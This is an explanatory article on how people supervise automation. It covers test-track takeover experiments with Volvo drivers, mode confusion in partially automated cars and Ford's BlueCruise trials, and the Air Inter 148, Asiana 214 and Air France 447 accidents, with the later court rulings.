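Victor and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested whether drivers already watching the road would intervene. They ran three test-track experiments with 106 Volvo Cars employees, none of whom developed driving automation or worked as test drivers. Each participant supervised a Volvo that drove very reliably for 30 minutes, following another car at up to 70 km/h. The car ahead then swerved, revealing a stationary object about 3 seconds away, either an inflatable car or a filled rubbish bag.

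In the first experiment, the Volvo braked by itself. In the other two, which involved 76 drivers, it neither braked nor gave a warning. Sixteen drivers had read detailed instructions about their duty to supervise and intervene. The other 60 had attended a training session about a week earlier on the system's limitations and the situations to watch for. All 76 received reminders if they looked away for too long or too often, and 30 also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

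The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and, where required, their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of the 76 drivers (28 per cent) crashed while looking at the object.

In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) used video of the same 76 drivers to time when each first looked surprised, touched the wheel, steered and braked. Those who crashed were generally later at every step, and some never touched the wheel. Drivers looked surprised sooner with the inflatable car than with the bag but steered at about the same time for both, so noticing the object earlier did not make them act earlier.

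Of the drivers who crashed, 95 per cent said they had expected the car to act, and all reported high trust in the automation's ability to handle the object. They gave these answers after the crash, so some may have been explaining it rather than recalling what they had believed. But their answers fit the video, in which drivers saw the object and waited.

Drivers also had little time to react. At 70 km/h, a car braking at 6 m/s² needs about 32 metres to stop, so with the object 60 metres away, they had to begin full braking within about 1.5 seconds. They had longer if they steered around it. The object had also been briefly visible 11 seconds before they reached it, according to Pipkorn and colleagues, or 14 seconds, according to Victor and colleagues, but the car ahead then hid it again. Most drivers avoided a crash, but no group drove manually, so we can't tell from the experiment how many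 would have crashed without automation.

Crash rates were similar whether or not drivers had to hold the wheel. But the groups had only 30 and 46 drivers, so the study could have missed a difference of roughly 20 percentage points. The requirement didn't eliminate crashes, but it may have reduced them somewhat.

#### Were the rules unclear?

The written rules clearly told drivers to supervise at all times and intervene when necessary. But the researchers had also told participants that the study was about their experience of "autonomous driving", and the car had then driven itself for half an hour without needing help with any obstacle. Both may have encouraged drivers to believe, despite the rules, that the car would avoid obstacles too.

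In related experiments, a more highly automated car issued a takeover request before the same event, and nobody crashed. With a request, drivers know they must act, but they also get extra warning, so this result doesn't show how much a clear rule helps on its own.

### Four causes that look alike

A driver who doesn't react may be looking elsewhere, thinking about something else, or waiting for the car to act. One who has lost skill may react in time but control the car badly. All four problems can lead to the same crash, and steering and braking records alone are often not enough to tell them apart.

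| Cause | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Eyes elsewhere | Video or eye tracking shows the driver looking away as the hazard develops |
| Mind elsewhere | The driver faces the hazard but shows no sign of noticing it |
| Trust that the system will act | The driver notices the hazard but acts late or not at all, and reports having expected the car to respond |
| Lost skill | The driver acts promptly but brakes or steers badly, and did better before using automation for a long time |

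By these tests, misplaced trust best explains most of the crashes on the Volvo test track. The drivers were looking at the object, and half an hour is far too short for someone to forget how to brake. Mind wandering is harder to rule out, because a person can look at a rubbish bag without registering that it is in the way. Interviews help, but they depend on drivers accurately remembering a few seconds.

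The causes also reinforce one another. In *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, Tivesten, Victor and colleagues (2019) studied where drivers looked during the half-hour before the object appeared. According to Pipkorn and colleagues' summary, three patterns were associated with crashing: looking at the road too little, staring unusually fixedly at the centre of the road, and responding slowly to attention reminders. The most common was looking at the road too little (70 per cent of the drivers who crashed). Trust may explain part of this, since people who trust automation more also tend to monitor it less. A driver who is looking at the hazard in the final seconds can therefore still be affected by poor attention over the previous half-hour.

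Cars often collect the wrong evidence for telling these causes apart. Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues (2019), in *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?*, examined Level 2 systems that seven manufacturers sold around 2017. Most measured engagement by the driver's steering or touch on the wheel, and only Cadillac's used a camera facing the driver. A camera shows where a driver is looking, but may not show whether the driver is ready to brake or is waiting for the car to do it.

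### Attention in everyday Level 2 use

Outside the test track, drivers can also choose to do something else, such as use a phone or the entertainment system. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* separates these activities from mind wandering, which happens unintentionally when driving is monotonous. The difference matters for deciding who is to blame, because a driver who can choose to put a phone away still can't simply decide to stay alert for an hour with almost nothing to do.

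Drivers spend more time looking away from the road during Level 2 driving, according to research described in *Classifying Advanced Driver Assistance System (ADAS) Activation from Multimodal Driving Data*, a study based on real-world driving. In hands-off Level 2 driving, their gaze also becomes more scattered and they glance less often at safety-critical areas, according to earlier findings summarised in *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information*.

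Inattention doesn't necessarily grow with each drive, though. In one of the two studies in *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, 45 drivers used partial automation on five drives. They looked away from the road about 20 per cent of the time, with no significant change from drive to drive. Those who had encountered the system's limits looked at the instrument cluster more than the others, but they didn't look away from the road more overall. Total time looking away from the road therefore doesn't distinguish a driver checking whether the automation is still on from one reading a message. Five drives are too few to show what happens after months of trouble-free use, and city streets probably hold a driver's attention better than an empty motorway.

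Supervisors who look at a hazard may still respond late. In a simulator, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* compared drivers' responses to hazards such as a pedestrian approaching the road. With Level 2 automation, drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre later and with less time to collision than when driving manually. Most manual drivers acted before a hazard became urgent. Automation had no consistent effect on how soon drivers first looked at the hazard, and the researchers acknowledge that the one significant difference may have been due to chance. A supervisor who sees the pedestrian must also decide whether the car will respond, which could account for some of the delay.

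### When automation helps people pay attention

Automation can also free attention for more important things. In research Bainbridge describes, pilots using an autopilot reported planning more deeply during aircraft emergencies, presumably because they didn't have to fly by hand as well. In abnormal environmental conditions they planned less deeply, perhaps because the autopilot was handling the conditions. In another study, people controlled a single variable better by hand, but an autopilot improved performance in a complex cockpit simulation.

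These results fit the evidence on complacency better than they may seem to. A pilot who knows there is an emergency has a reason to spend the attention that automation frees on dealing with it, while a driver on a quiet motorway has no such reason and may spend it on a phone or a daydream. Automation is therefore likely to help most when people are busy and already know that something is wrong, but late takeovers often begin when people have little to do and don't yet know of a problem.

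Good monitoring can narrow this gap. Victor and colleagues' reminders did keep drivers looking at the road. Tivesten and colleagues propose detecting disengaged drivers from their glances in real time, then limiting or switching off the automation to re-engage them. They identified the warning signs on a test track with no other traffic, so the signs may work less well where drivers have good reasons to look around. Making the automation fail more often would also give supervisors more to do, but Bainbridge rejects this because operators would stop trusting the system.

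She concludes that the response to failures that unfold within a few seconds must be automatic. Citing earlier research, she adds that people who share work with a computer must know which tasks it is handling and how. Otherwise, they face the same problems as a human team with no clear division of responsibility.

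## Why do drivers and pilots mistake what the automation is doing?

The tasks that an automated system handles can change several times in one journey. A driver may believe that the car is keeping a safe distance from the vehicle ahead when that function is off, and so brake too late. *What driver-related obstacles are involved in self-driving cars?*, a fact sheet from the Dutch road-safety institute SWOV, gives this example. It defines mode awareness as knowing the automation's current state, and therefore who is responsible for what. Mode confusion is being wrong about that state, and a mode error is the inappropriate action that results, such as the late braking here.

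People can be confused about what a mode does or about which mode is active, a distinction that *Raising Awareness for Confusion* (Plum and Shi, 2025) takes from earlier research. Someone who understands every mode can still misread the dashboard, and a clearer display of the mode's name helps with that. It doesn't help someone who reads the dashboard correctly but is wrong about what the mode covers.

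Modes can also change by themselves, as when a climbing aircraft reaches its selected altitude and the autopilot starts to hold it. In surveys and simulator studies during the 1990s, Nadine Sarter and David Woods found that such changes surprised even experienced airline pilots. Many pilots also had gaps in their knowledge of how the modes worked together, which tended to show up in unusual situations when time was short.

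### Air Inter 148 and the number 33

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 flying from Lyon to Strasbourg hit a mountain 10.5 nautical miles from the runway. Of the 96 people on board, 87 died. According to the Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993), the aircraft was descending on autopilot at 3,300 feet per minute, and neither pilot tried to stop the descent.

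Pilots could command a descent by setting either a rate in feet per minute, in vertical speed mode, or a slope in degrees, in flight path angle mode. Both modes used the same knob and the same small window. The window showed vertical speed in hundreds of feet per minute, so a descent of 3,300 ft/min appeared as −33, while a slope of 3.3° appeared as −3.3. The captain had given the slope as 3.3° during the approach briefing.

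To convert a slope into a rate of descent, multiply the speed over the ground by the tangent of the angle. A typical approach speed of 145 knots is about 14,700 ft/min, so with no wind a 3.3° slope gives

14,700 × tan 3.3° ≈ 850 ft/min

The aircraft was flying at about 180 knots when it began its descent. At that speed, following the same slope requires a descent rate of about 1,050 ft/min, but the autopilot descended at three times that rate.

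The Commission couldn't establish exactly what the captain did. He may have forgotten to change the mode, or pressed an identical button nearby that switched the altitude display to metres. Or he may have meant to use vertical speed but dialled in the number from his briefing out of habit. An electronic fault could have had the same effect, and investigators knew of one A320 on which this had happened. The Commission judged a mix-up by the crew "quite probable" and a fault "very improbable", according to FAA's *Airbus A320-111*, a summary of the investigation.

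The control panel made it easy to confuse modes. The mode button was in the centre, and the knob for starting a descent was some way to the right. A pilot could turn and pull the knob in one movement without touching the mode button. The digits in the window were three times as large as the letters that identified the mode. Airbus taught pilots to check every selection on the main flight display, but that display showed only the mode, not the rate or slope they had selected. A white box highlighted a new mode for ten seconds, but a pilot had to look almost straight at the label to read it.

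The crew were also hurried and new to the aircraft. The captain had flown the A320 for 162 hours and the co-pilot for 61. They had planned to approach from the other direction, but changed their plan about seven minutes before the descent when the controller warned of a delay. Air Inter crews rarely flew the type of approach they switched to.

#### Fifty-eight seconds to notice

The Commission's timeline shows how long the crew had to correct the error:

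| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 58 s | The descent begins |
| 44 s | The descent rate passes 1,000 ft/min, about the limit for a normal approach |
| About 40 s | The vertical speed display turns amber and stays amber |
| 28 s | The captain begins to extend the airbrakes because the aircraft is speeding up |
| 16 s | The captain remarks that they must watch the descent |
| 1 s | An automatic voice calls out "two hundred" feet |

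The autopilot issued no takeover request because it was following its settings. Air Inter had not fitted its A320s with a ground proximity warning system, after trials of early versions produced many false alarms. The crew therefore had to notice the problem themselves. For most of the descent, both pilots were concentrating on lining up with the runway, as the aircraft had turned too tightly and the co-pilot was suggesting corrections. The captain used the airbrakes to control the rising speed without asking what was causing it.

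Mode confusion therefore probably created the hazard, but it doesn't fully explain why nobody intervened. The crew had several clues that didn't depend on reading the mode, including the altimeter and the amber display, and they had far longer to respond than drivers do in takeover experiments. The Commission thought the captain was almost completely confident that the autopilot would do what he believed he had asked of it. Drivers on Volvo's test track showed similar misplaced trust, but the captain had probably set the autopilot incorrectly himself.

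The Commission said it could not show that the panel's layout alone had caused the error, but it found that pilots made many similar errors while training on the A320. Its *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface* called for the main flight display to show the selected rate or slope, and for the panel to show the value in unambiguous units. The FAA notes that the panel later showed all four digits of a vertical speed, so the same setting would read −3300, which is hard to confuse with −3.3. A crew who aren't watching the vertical path could still miss some other error.

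### Asiana 214 and the autothrottle that stopped holding speed

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Boeing 777 struck the sea wall in front of a runway at San Francisco, and three passengers died. The crew expected the autothrottle to maintain their speed, but it had entered a mode that does not maintain speed.

According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report AAR 14 01*, the aircraft was too high on its approach, so the pilot flying tried to descend faster by selecting a mode called flight level change. This mode takes the aircraft to the altitude selected on the panel. Less than a minute earlier, the pilot had selected 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was below that, so it began to climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which put the autothrottle into HOLD mode, in which it doesn't control speed. The pilot then pushed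 the nose down. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change to HOLD.

The pilot flying also misunderstood how the autothrottle worked. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, he expected it to resume controlling speed after he had moved the levers by hand. He also expected a protective feature to reactivate the autothrottle if the aircraft flew too slowly, but that feature didn't work in HOLD. Investigators found that other Asiana pilots also had gaps in their knowledge of the autothrottle, so a larger HOLD label would probably not have been enough.

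The NTSB's *Operational Factors* slides note that the pilot flying did not announce that he had selected flight level change. If he had, other pilots on the flight deck might have caught the error. The pilot monitoring was probably waiting for the aircraft to slow down enough to extend the flaps further, according to *Asiana 214*, an article in the trade magazine AIN. The same article describes how the crew nearly restored the autothrottle's speed control by accident. Switching off both flight directors (the steering cues on each pilot's display) would have reset the autothrottle, but the crew never had both off at the same time.

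#### How late the go-around began

The NTSB notes that Asiana required crews to have a stable approach by 500 feet above the airport. ISHN's *Crew errors caused crash of Asiana Flight 214 in San Francisco* reports that the crew did not begin a go-around (abandoning the landing and climbing away) until the aircraft was below 100 feet.

AIN's *Asiana Critical of Boeing 777's Autothrottle Design* (2014) reports that one of the crew called for more power about 7 seconds before impact, and that the control column began to shake about 3 seconds later to warn of a stall. About 3 seconds before impact, the aircraft was flying at 103 knots instead of its target of 137. The crew called for a go-around about 1.5 seconds before impact.

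Lift depends on the square of the speed, so at 103 knots a wing at the same angle to the air produces (103/137)², or 57 per cent, of the lift it produces at 137 knots. The engines take several seconds to build up power from idle, so the crew could not have regained the lost speed in time even if they had responded immediately to the shaking column.

#### Who was to blame?

The probable causes of the Asiana crash in San Francisco included the unintended deactivation of speed control, poor monitoring of airspeed, and a delay in starting the go-around after the crew knew they were too low and slow, according to the NTSB statement quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation. The board also listed the autothrottle's complexity and Boeing's unclear training material as contributing factors, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *NTSB: Asiana pilots to blame for crash in San Francisco*.

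Asiana accepted that the crew had failed to monitor their speed, but argued that the pilots had reasonably expected the autothrottle to maintain it. KQED reports that US and European regulators had already warned Boeing about the problem. Boeing blamed the pilots' actions and departures from procedure.

These arguments partly concern different stages of the accident. The autothrottle's confusing rules help explain why nobody advanced the thrust levers as the speed fell. They explain less well why three pilots missed a speed shown on their displays, although people check a value less often when they think a machine is controlling it. Confusion about the autothrottle doesn't explain why the crew delayed once they knew they were too slow.

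### A car with four modes

Cars have fewer modes than airliners, but drivers get far less training. Imagine a car with these four:

- *Manual*: the driver steers and controls the speed.
- *Cruise*: the car controls the speed and the driver steers.
- *Hands-on*: the car does both, and the driver watches the road with their hands on the wheel.
- *Hands-free*: the car does both, and the driver watches the road but may let go of the wheel.

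One button switches the car from manual to cruise, and a second adds steering, which puts it in hands-on mode. The table shows which mode follows each of the other events. A "mapped road" is a motorway where the manufacturer allows hands-free driving.

| Current mode | Driver brakes | Driver turns the wheel firmly | Mapped road begins | Mapped road ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Manual | Manual | Manual | Manual |
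| Cruise | Manual | Cruise | Cruise | Cruise |
| Hands-on | Manual | Cruise | Hands-free | Hands-on |
| Hands-free | Manual | Cruise | Hands-free | Hands-on |

Braking switches off all the automation, but turning the wheel switches off the automated steering and leaves the speed control running. If a driver in hands-free mode steers around some debris and then lets go of the wheel, they may expect the car to resume steering. But the car is now in cruise mode, which controls only its speed, so neither the driver nor the car is steering.

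At 120 km/h, a car pointing 1° away from the direction of its lane drifts sideways at 0.58 m/s. A 1.9-metre-wide car in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.8 metres to spare on each side, so it reaches the line in 1.4 seconds. That is about half the average takeover time in experiments. The car may not have issued a takeover request, because its software treats the driver's steering as an override.

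A driver who thinks turning the wheel switches everything off will make the opposite mistake. On an exit ramp, this driver may expect the car to slow down with no foot on the accelerator, but the car will hold its speed. A different design could let the brake turn off speed control but leave steering assistance on. This would add a fifth mode, and drivers who thought they had switched everything off might feel the wheel move in their hands.

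#### Comparing the car with the driver's beliefs

Engineers can look for such problems before anyone drives the car by comparing two sets of rules, one for how the car changes mode and one for how the driver thinks it does. They start both in the same mode, apply the same events to both, and list every combination of actual and believed modes that can occur. A combination is dangerous if the driver is responsible for something that they think the car is doing.

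Here is the check for a driver who believes that the car resumes steering after an override:

| Event | Actual mode | Believed mode | What nobody is doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver presses the cruise button | Cruise | Cruise | Nothing |
| Driver presses the steering button | Hands-on | Hands-on | Nothing |
| Mapped road begins | Hands-free | Hands-free | Nothing |
| Driver steers around debris, then lets go | Cruise | Hands-free | Steering |

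Engineers can represent a change that drivers fail to notice by leaving the event out of the driver's set of rules. For example, if the driver above misses the end of the mapped road, the car goes into hands-on mode while the driver still believes it is in hands-free mode.

Four actual modes and four believed modes make at most 16 combinations, few enough to check by hand. An airliner has far more, so researchers such as John Rushby have used model checkers, programs that explore every combination a system can reach.

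The check shows that a dangerous combination is possible, but not how often it will occur. It also requires engineers to know what drivers believe, and drivers don't all believe the same thing. In a doctoral thesis, *Designing Human-Machine Interaction for Trustworthy Automated Vehicles*, Kim (2024) surveyed people about which mode a car would be in after a driver intervened. In some scenarios, no single answer dominated. A car that behaves as one driver expects will then surprise another, so the designer also has to tell drivers clearly what has changed.

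### What drivers do with several levels in one car

Kim's thesis also includes an on-road study of 16 drivers near Gothenburg, Sweden. They drove a modified Volvo for about 45 minutes at up to 80 km/h, in manual mode, Level 2 and what they were told was Level 3, in which a person hidden in the back seat drove the car. Each participant used two dashboard displays.

To take control back from Level 3, drivers had to hold down two buttons on the steering wheel, but 15 of the 16 failed to do this correctly at least once. Some only put their hands on the wheel, probably thinking this was enough, and others pressed the buttons too briefly. They were responding to the takeover request, but the car was still in Level 3.

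Of these 19 failures, 16 happened with a display that only asked drivers to take over, and 3 with one that also told them to press and hold the buttons. The displays differed in other ways and the sample was small, but the gap in failures was large and the same people used both displays, so the clearer instructions probably prevented many failures. This is unusually direct evidence that an unclear request can delay a takeover even when the driver notices it and tries to respond.

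Other drivers were unsure what the car expected of them:

- Five drivers took their hands off the wheel in Level 2, on 11 occasions in total, although they were supposed to keep them on. In two cases their hands hovered near the wheel, as if they were testing the system.
- Three drivers kept their hands on the wheel in Level 3, where they could let go. One was still trying to work out how the two systems differed.
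- Three drivers accidentally switched off Level 2 by pressing a pedal, and didn't understand why it had stopped.
- Three drivers were unsure which mode they were in after taking over from Level 3. Two had expected the car to return to Level 2, but it returned to manual.

The confusion after taking over from Level 3 occurred only at the first request, so experience may help quickly. But these drivers had just heard an explanation of both systems and had someone beside them who could help. A car owner may have had no explanation and may get the first request at a much worse moment.

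Kim argues that better displays can't solve every problem, because the rules for changing mode also cause confusion. Kim describes a simulator experiment by Eom and Lee in which mode confusion was twice as common when drivers moved up and down through levels of automation as when they switched steering and speed control on and off separately. This supports Carsten and Martens' view that drivers think about what the car can do rather than about its level of automation.

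### Why mode confusion is hard to measure

Researchers can't reliably tell from a driver's behavior what the driver believes the automation is doing. Plum and Shi give the example of someone who reads and answers a text message in Level 2. The driver may think the car is in Level 3, or may know that it isn't and decide to text anyway. Correct behavior is also weak evidence that the driver understands, because a confused driver may do the right thing by chance or because the car prompted it.

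Behaviour can be a misleading sign of mode confusion, because drivers who text in Level 2 may know which mode they are in. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 out of 1,000 Level 2 drivers believe they are in Level 3 and that 80 per cent of those 50 text, while 10 per cent of the other 950 text despite knowing their mode. Of the 135 drivers who text, only 40, or about 30 per cent, are confused about the mode. A better mode display would not stop the other 95, because they are knowingly breaking the rules.

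Plum and Shi know of no standard test for mode awareness in driving, and recommend combining several measures. For example, an experimenter could record where drivers look and what they do, and also ask them which mode is active. But the question may prompt drivers to check the display.

There is also little evidence from everyday use. *Mode Awareness Interfaces in Automated Vehicles, Robotics, and Aviation* (Dönmez Özkan, Mirnig and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 103 publications. Most of the studies took place in simulators or laboratories, and the reviewers found only one long-term study of ordinary use, which followed Tesla drivers for six months. They also found that designers have no common vocabulary for modes. Most displays use words, but a word such as "assist" may not mean the same thing in two different systems.

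After a crash, people may disagree about whether the automation was even on. The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More* describes a Ford F-150 that hit a guardrail and rolled over on an exit ramp in Ohio. The passenger, a Ford engineer, said the driver had tried and failed to turn off BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system. Ford said its data showed that the system was inactive for the last 20 seconds and that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down. If Ford is right, the driver blamed BlueCruise for acceleration he was causing himself. Vehicle data can help establish which mode was active, but it can't show what the driver believed.

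### What Ford learned before it launched BlueCruise

Asking people what they expect a car to do avoids some of this guesswork. Ford did so in 2018 and 2019, while developing BlueCruise. The Wall Street Journal reviewed confidential presentations that Ford had given to NHTSA for an investigation that followed two fatal BlueCruise crashes in 2024.

In June 2018, Ford had more than 40 people drive a Cadillac with General Motors' Super Cruise system on a highway in Michigan. If the steering failed and the car left its lane, the driver was supposed to steer it back, but one in four wrongly believed that Super Cruise would do this. Four out of five missed the first warning to take the wheel, a flashing green light, though they noticed later warnings. That fits the experiments in which drivers took over more slowly after visual alerts than after sound or vibration.

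In 2019, Ford tested its prototype on a California highway. Sixty per cent of drivers wrongly believed that the car would return to its lane by itself, and more than half failed to press the correct cruise-control button. When Ford simulated an event that required drivers to take the wheel, 10 per cent didn't respond to the first warnings.

Ford told the newspaper that it had improved the dashboard graphics and messages before launching BlueCruise in 2021. It said that new users learned quickly, and that nearly all participants in pre-launch tests understood the "critical components" of the system after one drive. It also said that customer feedback and its own research since the launch had shown no sign of confusion. GM said that the 2018 study did not reflect its current system or how familiar customers now are with hands-free driving.

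These replies are partly reasonable. The studies tested early systems on new users, so they can't show how many BlueCruise owners are confused today. The samples may also have been small. With 40 drivers, a result of one in four is compatible with a true figure from about 12 to 38 per cent. But Ford's evidence of learning is also limited, because people who can explain their duties after one drive may not act on them months later. The Volvo drivers who crashed on the test track did so despite clear instructions to intervene.

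A product's name may also confuse people. Ford told NHTSA that one F-150 lacked the operating system BlueCruise needs to work, yet in other documents Ford calls that kind of equipment "hands-on" BlueCruise. The name BlueCruise can therefore refer both to a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel and to one that doesn't.

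## What happens when flight automation gives control back or acts against the pilots?

In the Strasbourg and San Francisco accidents, the automation kept working in a mode the pilots had misunderstood. Automation can also stop without notice and leave the pilots flying by hand, as on Air France flight 447 in 2009, or start moving the controls without a command from the pilots, as on two Boeing 737 MAX flights in 2018 and 2019. The Air France pilots had to work out why they suddenly had control, while the MAX pilots were already flying by hand and had to discover what else was moving the aircraft.

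### Air France 447: four minutes and 23 seconds

On the night of 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 with 228 people on board was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots at the controls. Ice crystals then probably blocked the pitot probes, the forward-facing tubes that measure airspeed. The speed readings began to differ from one another, and the autopilot disconnected.

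France's air-accident investigators, the BEA, reconstructed what followed in their final report of 2012, using recorders that search teams had recovered from the seabed:

| Time after disconnection | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The co-pilot in the right seat says he has the controls, and soon pulls the nose up |
| About 4 s | The stall warning begins to sound, twice and briefly |
| 11 s | The other co-pilot says they have lost the speeds |
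| 31 s | The left-hand speed display becomes correct again, showing about 50 knots less than before |
| 46 s | The stall warning starts to sound continuously; the pilot flying selects full power and pulls the nose up |
| 92 s | The other co-pilot takes control, and the pilot flying takes it back almost at once |
| 97 s | The captain returns; within seconds the stall warning stops |
| 4 min 12 s | The ground proximity warning sounds |
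| 4 min 23 s | The recordings end |

This was an excellent takeover by the measure that driving experiments use, because the pilot flying took control almost immediately, much faster than the average driver in a simulator. The aircraft was in good condition. The speed shown was wrong for only 29 seconds on the left display and at most 61 seconds on the right. Holding the nose angle and engine power near their normal cruise settings would have kept the aircraft flying safely until the readings were correct again.

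Instead, the pilot flying raised the nose to 11° within ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute. An airliner near its maximum altitude has little spare power, so it can climb that fast only by giving up speed. If thrust and drag cancel out, an aircraft that starts at speed *v* and climbs a height *h* ends up at √(*v*² − 2*gh*), where *g* is 9.81 m/s². Flight 447 was moving through the air at roughly 240 m/s and rose about 3,000 feet, or 914 metres:

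√(240² − 2 × 9.81 × 914) ≈ 199 m/s

That is 17 per cent slower, so at the same angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) the wing would produce about 31 per cent less lift, and the thinner air reduces it further. To stay up, the aircraft needs a larger angle of attack. Beyond a critical angle, the wing stalls: the airflow separates from it and lift falls sharply. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but neither co-pilot ever recognised that they needed to.

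#### An alarm with no explanation

The disconnection alert combined a visual signal with a sound like a cavalry charge. It made clear that somebody had to fly, but did not indicate why. The flight computers had detected a sudden drop in several speed readings, the pattern that blocked probes produce, but the central display listed only the consequences, such as the loss of autothrust, in messages that quickly replaced one another.

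One of those consequences was a change of control law, the set of rules the computers use to turn the pilot's stick movements into movements of the aircraft. In normal law, an A330's computers prevent a stall even if the pilot pulls the stick all the way back. When the speed readings failed, the aircraft switched to alternate law and lost that protection. The other co-pilot read the change aloud, but the BEA thinks the pilot flying may not have understood what it meant. If he still believed the aircraft couldn't stall, he had a reason to ignore a stall warning.

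Other signals may have misled him. The display showed a maximum speed but no minimum, which could suggest that the danger was flying too fast. The flight director's steering cues disappeared and reappeared several times, and shortly before the continuous stall warning they returned in a mode commanding a climb of 1,400 feet per minute. The BEA couldn't establish whether he followed them.

The cockpit was also noisy, with an altitude alert sounding for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning. One pilot pressed an illuminated button, possibly to silence the alert, but the button for that was the unlit one beside it.

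#### Why the stall warning stopped

The stall warning depended on the measured angle of attack. By design, the computers treated that measurement as invalid when the measured airspeed was below 60 knots. As the aircraft fell, its angle of attack rose above 40° and the measured speeds dropped below that limit. The warning stopped after sounding for 54 seconds, even though the aircraft was in a far deeper stall than when the warning had started.

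This reversed what the pilots would expect. When the pilot flying correctly pushed the nose down, the measurements became valid again and the warning came back. On at least two occasions he responded by pulling up, which was the wrong action but silenced the warning.

The captain entered the cockpit just as the warning first stopped and had not seen how the descent began. The intermittent alarm then made it harder for him to work out what was wrong. But the BEA thought it was doubtless too late by then to recover control, so the misleading warning helps explain the last three minutes more than it helps explain the loss of control.

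#### Two pilots, no agreed plan

At first the co-pilots divided the work as pilots are trained to do, with one flying and the other trying to identify the failure. But the second pilot turned to the failure before the aircraft was flying steadily, so for several seconds nobody was effectively checking its path. When he noticed the climb, he told his colleague several times to descend, but didn't give a target altitude or nose angle. The BEA considered these instructions imprecise but good enough for the short term. The nose came down somewhat, and he went back to the failure while the aircraft was still climbing.

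It was also unclear who was in charge. The captain had left without formally naming his replacement, though he had implied that it was the pilot flying, who had 807 hours on the A330 and its sister aircraft, the A340. The other co-pilot had 4,479 hours and held a management post at the airline. He soon took the lead in practice, although nobody had transferred command to him. At 92 seconds he took control, saying only "controls to the left", and the pilot flying took it back without a word. Late in the descent, both men were moving their sidesticks at the same time. On an Airbus, one pilot can't easily see what the other is doing with his sidestick.

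These last confusions came after the stall had developed. The more damaging failure was in the first minute, when the better-placed pilot saw the climb and asked for a descent but didn't make sure it happened.

#### Would a clearer rule have saved the flight?

The airline already had a procedure for unreliable airspeed, and all three pilots had practised a version of it in a simulator in the 2008–09 training season. That exercise included none of the messages they faced over the Atlantic, and neither co-pilot called for the procedure. With a single message naming the failure, they would not have had to diagnose it themselves. The BEA recommended that EASA study such a warning.

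The missing message was probably not the whole problem, however. The BEA reviewed earlier flights on which crews had lost their speed readings in cruise. Those crews hadn't carried out the emergency manoeuvre either, and almost all who heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant, but their aircraft stayed close to their flight paths. Flight 447 differed because one of the pilots pulled hard on the stick in the first ten seconds, before either could have read a message and acted on it. A clearer message probably wouldn't have prevented the pull, though it might well have helped them recover over the next half-minute.

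### Manslaughter on appeal

French courts have disagreed about whether Air France and Airbus caused the deaths. In April 2023, a Paris court acquitted both companies of manslaughter. It found that they had been careless and negligent, but that nobody could show a certain causal link to the crash, according to Estado de Minas' *Decisão judicial sobre acidente aéreo Rio-Paris será emitida em maio* (2025). Prosecutors had asked for the acquittal, but on appeal they argued that Airbus had underestimated the probe failures and told crews too little about them, and that Air France hadn't trained its pilots to deal with them.

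On 21 May 2026, the Paris appeal court convicted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter and fined each the maximum of €225,000. AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) reports that the court held them "solely and entirely responsible". The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said that the lower court had ignored the chain of causes in which the pilots acted. Associated Press' *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026) reports that both companies said they would appeal, Airbus to France's highest court.

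The conviction is compatible with the BEA's finding that the pilots' inputs destabilised the aircraft, since a company can be responsible for letting pilots fly unprepared. The word "solely" is harder to reconcile with the investigation, which also found that EASA had examined icing of the probes and decided not to require their replacement. Airbus and Air France had already decided to replace them, and the first aircraft got its new probes two days before the crash.

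### Startle and surprise

The BEA attributed the first pull on the stick partly to "startle". Psychologists use that word more narrowly. In a 2017 paper on unexpected events in the cockpit, Annemarie Landman and colleagues define startle as a fast, mostly physical reaction to something sudden and intense, such as a loud alarm. Surprise is what people feel when events don't fit their understanding of the situation. It can occur without startle, as when a pilot slowly realises that the speed is wrong, and it can last until the person finds an explanation that fits.

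The distinction between startle and surprise helps explain flight 447. A startle reaction passes quickly, so it can account for a sharp pull on the stick but not for a minute of holding the nose too high. The BEA found the first input fairly easy to understand, but its persistence much harder. Prolonged surprise fits that persistence better, because the crew never found an explanation that made sense of all the alarms.

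Simulator experiments suggest that surprise also weakens skills that pilots have practised. In one, published in 2013 by Stephen Casner, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, 18 airline pilots faced stalls, wind shear and engine failures in a Boeing 747 simulator, sometimes in the familiar form used in training and sometimes unexpectedly. The pilots responded much as they had learned to when the events took the familiar form, but their responses were slower and varied more when the events were unexpected.

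Landman's group tested only stall recovery, with 20 airline pilots in a moving simulator. Each pilot recovered from one stall they expected and one they didn't. Although they had practised the recovery procedure beforehand, they had more trouble following it when the stall surprised them.

Both samples are small, and the measured effect probably understates the real one, because even the "surprised" pilots knew they were in a simulator experiment where something was likely to happen. A real crew hours into a quiet night flight has far less reason to expect an emergency.

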